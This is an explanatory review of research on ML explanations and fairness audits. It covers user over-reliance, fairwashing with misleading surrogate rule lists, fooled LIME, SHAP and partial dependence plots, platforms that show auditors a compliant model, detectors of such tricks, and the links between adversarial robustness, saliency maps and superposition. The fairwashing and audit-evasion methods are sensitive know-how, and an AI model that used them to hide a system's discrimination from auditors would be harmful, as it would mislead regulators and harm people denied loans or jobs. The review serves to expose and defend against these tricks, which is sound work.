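One likely reason is over-reliance, or following a model's recommendations even when they are wrong. One participant in the loan experiment, who knew the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to notice the bias that worked through universities. In the analyses of the explanations' effects, they also made less equal decisions.

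Explanations can also help people rationalise a recommendation. Without charts, some participants in the loan study relied on their own opinions of the universities, and one had never heard of a mixed college that the model favoured. When they saw charts, participants began to describe the women's colleges as bad and the mixed ones as good, which matched the model's weights. Some added up the positive and negative bars and accepted the total, even when removing the biased feature would have reversed it. Goyal and colleagues cite a related experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led to more unfair decisions even after participants stopped seeing the model's predictions.

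People may also mistake detail for quality. Correll and colleagues use "trust junk", a term from earlier work on data visualisation, for material that raises trust without helping anyone assess the model. They link it to a halo effect reported by other researchers, in which people assume that a model is as good as its explanation looks. A lot of detail may also persuade readers that they cannot check the system and might as well accept it. In the bar exam experiment, satisfaction with the explanation and trust in the model rose together. This fits both accounts, but the experiment did not test them separately. The evidence for rationalisation comes mostly from written comments.

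### What helped

After judging ten applicants, all the loan participants learned that the model had predicted repayment for 60% of men and only 40% of women. They also learned that this gap failed a common legal guideline that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart of how strongly each university was associated with men or women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

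The table shows the estimated effects for participants whose profiles included universities. The last column shows the change in the ratio of women's to men's predicted repayment rates. This ratio was 0.67 for the model alone. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Comparison | Fairness rating (out of 5) | Gave unfairness as a reason | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none, before disclosure | +0.11 | −3 points | **−0.10** |
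| Both disclosures, without explanations | **−0.42** | **+16 points** | +0.06 |
| Both disclosures, with explanations | **−0.66** | **+22 points** | **+0.16** |
| Explanations and both disclosures, against neither | **−0.46** | **+15 points** | +0.03 |

The disclosures helped people notice the bias whether or not they had explanations. They made decisions significantly more equal only for people who also had explanations, and lowered those people's accuracy by about 2 points. But this improvement in equality mostly made up for the harm that the explanations had done. People who received both were better at recognising the bias than people who received neither, but no better at correcting it.

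The ratio also rose, by 0.10, among participants who had explanations and were told about the gap between men and women but not about its link to universities. When the model used gender directly, disclosing the gap led participants with explanations to predict repayment for more women, but the improvement in the ratio was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Because everyone received some disclosure, part of the change could come from practice or from the fairness questions asked between the two rounds.

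A more recent experiment appears more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to make parole decisions in three ways: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order varied between participants. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was 27.1 percentage points when participants decided alone, 18.8 with the recommendation, and 14.4 with the recommendation and the chart.

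However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. The 8 decisions made alone covered only four candidates from each racial group, so a single decision moved the gap by 25 points and large gaps could easily arise by chance. Tossing a fair coin for every candidate would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32, almost exactly the pattern Daish and colleagues reported. They ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but the coin-toss figures give good reason to doubt this. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the charts made decisions fairer. The charts also showed random numbers rather than describing a real model.

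### Evidence from professionals

Loan officers have more experience and more at stake than crowd workers, so they might respond differently. The largest relevant study involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with either fair or biased AI recommendations. It was run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In a summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased recommendations as the fair ones. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

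This suggests that professional experience alone does not enable people to recognise a biased recommendation. The experiment compared fair and biased recommendations, so it provides only indirect evidence about explanations. According to an earlier summary from EU Policy Lab (2024), the professionals also largely ignored the AI's advice, which would limit the influence of any explanation attached to it. Comparable experiments with judges are hard to find, as are large preregistered trials of explanations with any profession.

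## Can an explanation make an unfair model look fair?

Irrelevant detail can make a biased model look better without anyone intending it. A lender that expects complaints has a motive to do this on purpose, by picking the explanation that makes its model look fairest. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*, which is mainly about surrogate models. A lender can keep its black box secret and give an auditor a short, readable rule list instead. The auditor can then understand every rule without learning how the lender actually decides.

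### The arithmetic of a false surrogate

Suppose a black box approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses ten of the approved applicants in A and approves ten of the refused applicants in B will approve 50 in each group and show no gap. It agrees with the black box on 180 of the 200 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%.

Changing only group B's outcomes, with 20 extra approvals, lowers fidelity by the same amount when the groups are equal in size, but by much less when B is a minority. If 900 applicants belong to A and 100 to B, approving 20 more people in B closes the gap with only 20 disagreements in 1,000. Overall fidelity is 98%, although the surrogate disagrees with the model about one in five members of B. An auditor who required 95% fidelity would reject the first surrogate and accept this one.

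In general, the smallest loss of fidelity that can hide a gap is the size of the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population (here 20% × 10% = 2%). Overall fidelity therefore gives smaller groups less protection. Reaching this minimum takes a surrogate flexible enough to change exactly the right people's outcomes. A short rule list treats everyone who matches a rule alike, so it usually loses more fidelity.

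### How much room there is in practice

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on the Adult census data and on the records of about 6,000 defendants in Florida. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a black box of many decision trees that vote. They then generated hundreds of rule lists and chose the most faithful one whose parity gap was at most half the black box's. On the census data, the gap between men and women was 13 points for the black box and 5.8 for the chosen list, which had 90.8% fidelity. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed sex second for the black box and last for the rule list. On the court data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the black box and 8 for the chosen list, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%.

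By the formula above, hiding this much of the gap required losing at most 3.6 points of fidelity on the census data and 4.5 on the court data. Most of the actual loss probably came from approximating a random forest with a short rule list, which would also lower the fidelity of a surrogate that wasn't designed to hide the gap. An auditor should still reject an explanation that is wrong about a quarter of defendants, whatever the reason, so the census result is more worrying.

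Making an unfair model look fair is even easier when explaining a single decision, because the surrogate has to match the black box for only one person. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income band, and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same result and showed no gap among those matches.

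In a second paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues used four datasets, several kinds of black box and four definitions of fairness. The table shows the fidelity of logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the black box.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Black boxes' parity gap | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | Sex | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
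| Marketing (Portuguese bank customers) | Age | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (Florida defendants) | Race | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwanese card holders) | Sex | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks because there was little unfairness to hide. The other three rows involve gaps that a regulator would care about.

An auditor could not reliably expose a false surrogate by trying it on new people or by waiting for the company to update its model. The surrogates were about as faithful, and looked about as fair, on people the researchers had held back as on those they were built for. Many also transferred to other black-box models. On the census data, one surrogate that matched a neural network 95% of the time matched three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time. A company could therefore keep using the same misleading explanation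 for later decisions and later models.

Aïvodji and colleagues explain the problem using the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind that perform about equally well. Many surrogates copy a black box almost equally well, but some have much smaller parity gaps than others. The range of gaps within the set shows how much fairwashing is possible. It was wider on the census data than on COMPAS, which fits the fidelity figures above. An auditor with enough access to compute this range could also check whether the gap of a company's surrogate is suspiciously close to the smallest in the set.

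### Explanations that rely on artificial people

LIME and SHAP have a different weakness because they query a model on artificial inputs, many of which describe people who could hardly exist. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can treat such inputs differently from real people. In tests on data about reoffending, local crime rates and German loans, the explanations mostly attributed a model's decisions to harmless features, even when it decided almost all real cases purely by race or sex. LIME was easier to mislead than SHAP.

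Partial dependence plots share this weakness. To draw one for drivers' age, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. The curve is meant to show the effect of age, but it partly depends on predictions for impossible cases, such as 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) uses French motor insurance data to show that a model can produce nearly flat plots for age and vehicle value while keeping most of its original predictions for real drivers. It shows the same for age and race on the COMPAS dataset. In a simulation, weak correlations among six features were enough to make this possible, so an auditor cannot rule out the problem by checking that no two features are strongly correlated.

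A flat curve can also mislead with no manipulation at all, if a feature raises predictions for some people and lowers them for others.

These results matter because regulators read such plots. Xin and colleagues report that, under guidance from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, insurers that use tree-based models should supply plots relating each feature to the predicted outcome and give a rational explanation for what the plots show. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires*, an article from the business school where Hooker works, extends the warning to company boards, which may approve a model because its plots look good without necessarily approving the decisions it will make.

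### Detecting a false surrogate

A surrogate can be misleading even when its overall fidelity is high, so an obvious check is to measure fidelity within each group. This would catch the surrogate in the minority example, which matches the model for everyone in A but only 80% of B, but not the surrogate in the first example, which has 90% fidelity in both groups.

Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed a detector called FRAUD-Detect that also treats the two directions of error separately. For each group, it measures how many of the black box's approvals the surrogate copies and how many of its refusals the surrogate turns into approvals. The table shows these measures for the first example and for an added surrogate that makes the same kinds of error equally often in both groups.

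| | Black box | Even-handed surrogate | False surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in A and B | 60%, 40% | 59%, 41% | 50%, 50% |
| Parity gap | 20 points | 18 points | 0 points |
| Fidelity in A and B | – | 95%, 95% | 90%, 90% |
| Approvals copied in A and B | – | 95%, 95% | 83%, 100% |
| Refusals turned into approvals in A and B | – | 5%, 5% | 0%, 17% |

The last two rows expose the false surrogate because its errors disadvantage A and favour B. FRAUD-Detect combines the differences between groups into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a chosen threshold.

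The even-handed surrogate also understates the gap, by 2 points, though it wasn't designed to deceive. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this always happens when an imperfect surrogate has the same two error rates in both groups. Its gap equals the black box's gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18. They conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the black box is unfair. That is too strong, because the proof covers only surrogates with the same rates in both groups. A surrogate whose rates differ between groups can show the true gap, as did the earlier one that wrongly approved five people in group B and wrongly refused five others. The result does show that an understated gap doesn't prove dishonesty, so the detector needs a threshold above zero.

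That threshold is difficult to choose because a lower one leaves less room to hide unfairness but flags more honest companies. The researchers tested how much a company could hide if it knew about the detector. One black box trained on COMPAS data had a gap of 21.4 points, and a surrogate could hide all of it without setting off the alarm when the threshold was 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, a surrogate could still hide half of the gap, reducing it to 10.7 points. On the bar exam data discussed earlier, LIME's fidelity for one racial group was 21 points below average even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone, so an alarm justifies an investigation but does not prove intent.

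FRAUD-Detect also requires the black box's decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has these can calculate the parity gap without a surrogate. The detector is still useful for testing whether the company's explanation was honest. It may also help when the only available records come from people who complained. Refused applicants are more likely to complain, which distorts approval rates in these records, but the detector examines approvals and refusals separately.

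Defences for feature attributions are less developed. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. On COMPAS data, the combined score withstood a wider range of manipulated models than either method alone. But if either score for race is zero, the product is also zero. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the combined score against a model designed to mislead it, so the comparison favours their method.

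*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) instead proposes a measure of explanation quality called AXE. In a recreation of Slack and colleagues' experiment, correct explanations had a better average AXE score than manipulated ones in every test. An auditor who receives only one explanation from a company would still need a correct one to compare it with, or need to know what score to expect.

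### Explanations from an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that better detection will not solve the underlying problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. They argue that explanations of individual decisions are useless or even harmful in adversarial settings, because the bank has no incentive to reveal anything the applicant could use against it.

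Their main reason is that a complicated black box has no single true explanation for a decision. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the reference data, and each choice can change the result. In their experiments, two models that agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions could have quite different SHAP values for the same patient. In a toy example, changing the reference data moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. On a German credit dataset, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a company can often choose one that leaves out sensitive attributes, and it can do so without lying because all of the possible explanations may be true.

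Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner can check an explanation only by querying the model. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanation and test the decisions for discrimination directly.

There is strong evidence that companies have a wide choice of explanations, but weaker evidence that this choice always lets them hide a particular bias. Explanations can differ greatly and still all give weight to race. The Rashomon set results suggest that how much a company can deceive an auditor depends on the data and on how much fidelity the auditor demands.

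A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data. That would stop companies from picking whichever explanation makes their model look best. It would not solve the problem that Slack and colleagues and Xin and colleagues identified, because both teams misled standard, publicly documented methods, and the company would still choose its own model.

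Post-hoc methods may still be useful if the examiner runs them. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and say the important thing is who designs and carries them out. An examiner who finds a gap in approval rates could, for instance, use Shapley values to split it among features and decide where to look next. The results could still mislead the examiner if the method relies on artificial inputs. But an examiner who has already measured the gap on real decisions would know that a harmless-looking explanation was incomplete.

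The advice to test decisions directly is little help to a single refused applicant, who cannot query the model and sees only one decision. She has to rely on a regulator or pool her records with those of other applicants. Bordt and colleagues exclude cooperative settings from their claim. They also expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

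### Checking against independent data

Direct testing works only if the examiner sees the same decisions as everyone else. Under EU laws such as the Digital Services Act, auditors often query an online platform through a dedicated interface that the platform runs. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, point out that the platform could use a compliant model for this interface and a discriminatory one for the public. They argue that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect this as long as the answers pass the fairness test. More queries don't help, because they only reveal more about the compliant model.

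They propose comparing the auditor's interface with a second source outside the platform's control, such as the results that ordinary users see. They simulated this on the census data, with a model that gave women favourable predictions at only 24% of the rate for men, far below the usual 80% guideline. The simulated platform could appear to comply by changing about a third of women's unfavourable results on the auditor's interface. The public results did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to compare the two sources, and detected the manipulation 70% of the time with a false alarm rate of 5%.

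This result is useful because real sources rarely match perfectly, but it holds only if the platform cannot tell the auditor from ordinary users and the auditor independently measures the accuracy of the gender guesses. If the platform supplied this figure, it could exaggerate the error and pass its manipulation off as noise.

An auditor could also check a model's answers against their own knowledge of what the right answers should be. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) work out when this can prevent manipulation and how much unfairness a platform can still hide. They warn regulators not to rely on public datasets for this knowledge, because a platform can access the same data and easily fool the auditor.

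### Evidence from deployed systems

None of this work documents a company that deliberately used a manipulated explanation to make a discriminatory model look fair. All the demonstrations of fairwashing come from experiments in which researchers built the unfair models themselves, mostly on a few public datasets.

The closest evidence from a deployed system comes from Facebook, where Andreou and colleagues found that the reasons users were given for seeing particular adverts were "incomplete and can be misleading" (cited in Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020). They suggested that a malicious company could use such gaps to hide its true reasons, but this does not show that Facebook did so. Le Merrer and Trédan argue more generally that users cannot rely on explanations from a remote system they cannot inspect, just as a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race can claim it was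 because of their shoes.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and to similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. They take these as signs that the threat is more than theoretical. However, technical faults can also cause such mismatches, and neither example involved an explanation of a model's decision.

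The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because to prove one, an outsider would need the company's explanation, an independent record of its decisions, and probably internal documents showing intent.

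## Are robust models easier to interpret, and interpretable models harder to fool?

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly and deliberately to mislead a model. Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have saliency maps that look more sensible, and networks trained to have sensible maps tend to be harder to fool. Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2023 and comes from image classifiers. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether robustness and sensible maps have a common cause inside the networks.

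### What adversarial training does to saliency maps

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. At each training step, an attack program searches for the change to a training image, within a small fixed limit, that most increases the network's error, usually by following the gradient for several steps. The network then learns from the altered image with its original, correct label. This pushes the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image.

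Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A normally trained network classified 95% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none under a strong attack. An adversarially trained network classified 76% correctly without an attack and 58% under the strong attack.

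In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed an unexpected benefit of adversarial training. The saliency maps of normally trained networks look like random speckle, while those of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other details that people consider important. They hypothesized that a network can withstand small changes to its input only by relying on features that those changes leave intact. Human vision also ignores such changes, so the two should rely on similar features.

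Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the effect in networks that use randomized smoothing as well as in adversarially trained networks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's scores for them. They altered photographs step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, allowing changes large enough to see. The results looked like noisy versions of the original photographs when the network was ordinary, but began to resemble the chosen class when it was smoothed or adversarially trained. These pictures often lacked overall coherence, as with a solar dish that consisted of several overlapping dishes.

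*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an overview of the field, points out that researchers have relied largely on looking at pictures to claim that robust networks are closer to human perception. A proper test would need human subjects and a precise definition of what counts as human-like.

More robustness doesn't always produce better-looking maps. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared networks' gradients with the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, under all three training methods they tried. They argue that the useful kind of robustness applies to changes that lead away from realistic images. A network should ignore static added to a photograph of a dog, but it has to respond to a change that turns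 the dog into a cat. If training suppresses both responses, accuracy falls and the maps get worse.

### Why the link holds in linear models

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove an exact link for the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total.

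Take an input x = (1, 2) and weights w = (3, 4). The score, w·x, is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. An attacker who wants to flip the answer has to bring this score to zero. The fastest way is to move the input directly against the weights, which lowers the score by the length of w, written ||w||, for every unit of distance. Here that length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the attacker has to move the input by 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2. In general, the distance to the decision boundary is

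|w·x| / ||w||.

With weights of (4, −3), the score is 4 − 6 = −2 and the weight vector's length is again 5, so moving the input by only 0.4 flips the answer.

In this type of classifier, the formula for robustness at a given input also measures how well the saliency map matches that input. The map is the gradient of the score, which is w. The formula equals the length of x multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and w, so it is largest when they point along the same line. The weights (3, 4) lie about 10 degrees from the input (1, 2), while (4, −3) lie about 100 degrees from it, which is close to a right angle. For an image, a small angle means that the map is strong where the image is bright, so the object shows up in the map.

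Adding a constant to the score can change a classifier's robustness without changing its saliency map. If the first classifier subtracts 10 from every score, as a lender might subtract a pass mark, the score for (1, 2) drops from 11 to 1. The attacker now needs to move the input by only 0.2. The saliency map is still (3, 4), so it resembles the input as closely as before.

Neural networks contain many such constants. A network's gradient also changes from one input to another, so the saliency map for one image may be a poor guide to where the decision boundary lies. With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary depends on the difference between two classes' scores, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of only one class's score.

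Etmann and colleagues tested this link by training networks with different degrees of robustness. The typical match between map and image rose with typical robustness on both MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although the match eventually levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, the two measures were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A clear map of one photograph is therefore poor evidence that the network's answer for that photograph is hard to change.

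### Does a sensible map describe the model better?

A map can look meaningless and still be accurate. In the linear example, (4, −3) looks nothing like the input, but it describes the classifier perfectly because the weights fully determine the classifier's behaviour. The speckled map of an ordinary network may also be accurate. A gradient correctly measures the effect of very small changes, and adversarial examples show that such networks respond to patterns that look like noise.

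Adversarial training therefore produces a different model rather than a better explanation of the old one. Someone who needs to know why an existing network made a decision learns little from the clearer saliency maps of its robust replacement. In randomized smoothing, for example, the smoothed model's saliency map is the average of the original network's maps over many noisy copies of the image. This average is an exact map of the smoothed model, but it hides the speckle in the original network's maps.

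A map's sensible appearance is also weak evidence that it is right. A program that traced the edges in a photograph would draw a convincing map without using any model. Noack and colleagues note that several popular methods for producing cleaner maps fail basic checks that other researchers have proposed, such as whether the map responds properly when the model changes. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating their measure with interpretability. On MNIST, a network may recognise a 3 partly because a stroke is missing, and a good map should highlight that blank area. Highlighting it does not raise the score on their measure, because the blank pixels have a value of zero.

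There is one good reason to expect robust networks to have more informative saliency maps. A gradient describes a model only near one input, and it describes a larger area when the model is closer to linear. In Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the more robust networks behaved more like linear models. The most robust MNIST networks, however, became less linear.

Adversarial training does not remove spurious correlations. It discourages a network from relying on patterns that a tiny change to the image can erase. The snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' photographs covers much of the image, so a network that detects snow could be quite robust and produce a clear saliency map of the snow. The map would help an auditor who thought to question it, but the network would still be relying on the snow.

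### Training networks to have human-like gradients

The opposite approach is to train for better gradients and see whether robustness follows. The simplest version, gradient regularisation, penalises large gradients during training. If the gradient is small, a small change to the input has little effect on the output. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed in 2018 that the penalty protects networks against several common attacks, and found the resulting maps easier to interpret. The smaller gradients would explain the robustness on their own, so the result cannot show whether the clearer maps contributed to it.

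Noack and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They penalised large gradients and rewarded the network when its saliency map for the correct class matched a target map. They took some target maps from an adversarially trained network and others from a normally trained one, and scrambled the pixels of a third set. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly. The first attack limits the total change to an image, and the second limits the change to each pixel.

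| Training | No attack | Total change limited | Change per pixel limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Small gradients only | 85.4 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| Small gradients and scrambled maps | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| Small gradients and maps from a normal network | 84.4 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
| Small gradients and maps from a robust network | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

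Small gradients account for most of the improvement against the first attack, since even scrambled maps raise accuracy from 12% to 58%. Against the second, the content of the maps matters much more. In another experiment on MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled increasing shares of the pixels in the target maps, from 10% to 100%. Robustness fell steadily even though the gradients got smaller, so gradient size cannot fully explain robustness.

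But the maps that helped came from a network that was already robust. Maps from a normal network did no better than scrambled ones, so the new network may have copied some of the robust network's behaviour. Noack and colleagues reply that cleaning up the target maps by averaging over noisy copies raised accuracy under the second attack from 8.2% to 14.3%. This gives some support to the idea that clarity itself helps. They don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network, and that network was more robust than the new one in every CIFAR-10 test.

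In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) later trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, using several datasets and types of network. This made the networks significantly more robust, and robustness increased as the gradients became better aligned. Adding the same objective to existing adversarial training methods also improved those methods. These results make it more likely that the link runs in both directions, at least for images.

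### Models that are interpretable by design

A network with human-like gradients is still not interpretable in the stricter sense, because nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. Interpretability does not make a model robust either. The two linear classifiers above are equally easy to understand, but at the input (1, 2) one is more than five times as easy to fool as the other. If interpretable models are more robust in practice, it must be because of the features they use.

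Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested this on software that rates the emotions in film music. Their interpretable model is a concept bottleneck model. A neural network converts a recording into seven scores for qualities that musicians recognise, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. A weighted sum of these scores then gives a rating for each of eight emotions. A listener can see that a high tension rating came mainly from, say, dissonance, but not how the network derived the dissonance score from the sound, so the model is only partly interpretable.

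They compared it with two black boxes. One predicted emotions directly, and the other had the same seven-number bottleneck but wasn't trained to tie those numbers to musical qualities. The researchers included the second to check whether the shape of the network alone made a difference. They also trained an adversarially robust version of each black box. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and human ratings on unaltered recordings, where 1 is perfect.

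| Model | Correlation without an attack |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 |
| Black box with unlabelled bottleneck | 0.70 |
| Interpretable model | 0.67 |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Black box with unlabelled bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 |

Under attack, the interpretable model's errors grew much less than those of the two ordinary black boxes, and about as little as those of the adversarially trained models. On unaltered recordings, it lost about as much correlation as the adversarially trained models did, though the average size of the errors was nearly the same for all five models. Training it required no adversarial examples, but musicians had to rate the seven qualities in 5,000 recordings, and such ratings would be expensive in most fields.

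Those extra recordings weaken the conclusion. The black boxes learned only from the 360 excerpts in the emotion dataset, while the interpretable model also learned from the 5,000 rated excerpts. More varied training data might have made it more robust even if the seven qualities had been meaningless to people. The comparison with the unlabelled bottleneck rules out the network's shape as the cause, but not the data. The test set also had only about 36 excerpts, and the significance tests appear to count each one once for each of ten training runs, which would exaggerate their certainty. Hoedt and colleagues stress that they studied one model and one task.

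### The overlapping-features hypothesis

In their 2022 work on what they called superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggested a possible reason why robustness and interpretability go together. In this research, a "feature" is a property that a network represents internally, such as "contains fur", rather than an input like income. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions have to overlap, and activating one feature then slightly activates others.

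Overlap between features usually does little harm, because only a few features are active at once and the network can filter out weak signals. Suppose that "contains fur" overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each, and that the network treats any signal below 0.2 as zero. If one of the other features has a strength of 1, it adds 0.1 to "contains fur", which the network ignores. But an attacker can raise all 100 features by 0.05 each. Each then adds only 0.005, but together they add 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the network detects fur that isn't there.

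Overlap also makes networks harder to interpret, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Reducing overlap could therefore improve both robustness and interpretability. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as overlap developed in Elhage and colleagues' small artificial networks.

### Evidence for and against it since 2025

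Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the hypothesis in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they increased the overlap between features by making them active less often, the networks became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. The amount of overlap did not fully explain vulnerability, which dropped temporarily when the features settled into opposite pairs. Robust networks were also often harder to fool than their overlap would predict.

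Nobody knows the true features of a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis measured overlap indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a layer's activity into a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. On ImageNet classifiers, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less overlap. Images altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last part of the network as unaltered images did, as the hypothesis predicts. Shi and colleagues caution that robust networks might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, which the experiment did not test.

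Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made a more precise prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained simple networks to separate many classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, which made the features overlap. From the overlaps, they calculated which direction of attack should work best. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search pointed in almost exactly that direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0. The overlaps also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared and all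 1,000 attacks failed.

The results for realistic image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer just before the output to different widths, again on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. Shi and colleagues report, however, that the classifiers' robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these widths. Widening the layer changed the pattern of successful attacks but did not make the networks hard to fool. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because features in earlier layers may still have overlapped. It does fit Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

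In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea that overlap between features causes vulnerability. They also used sparse autoencoders, but weighted each feature by its share of the network's activity. Four equally active features count as 4, while one feature with 97% of the activity and three with 1% each count as only about 1.2. If overlap causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the number of features per neuron. It did so for hard tasks and narrow networks, by up to 60% with ten classes. But the count rose for two-class tasks, sometimes doubling, and wide networks gained features even with ten classes.

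Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis. It certainly contradicts the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. It is weaker evidence about overlap, because a wide network with a simple task may have enough spare capacity to add features without making them overlap. The absolute counts also depend on the autoencoder's design, so they cannot reliably show whether a network had run out of capacity.

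Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers a reason why adversarial training sometimes reduces overlap. Small networks like Gorton and Lewis's received 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, they had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tested, even where normally trained networks kept all 100. Representing fewer features reduced the overlap. The experiment's design largely accounts for such a consistent result. The attacks could be several times larger than the highest value a weak feature ever took, so the networks could hardly have kept those features. Elimadi's findings are also compatible with Bereska and colleagues', because a network with five times as many features as dimensions has no spare capacity.

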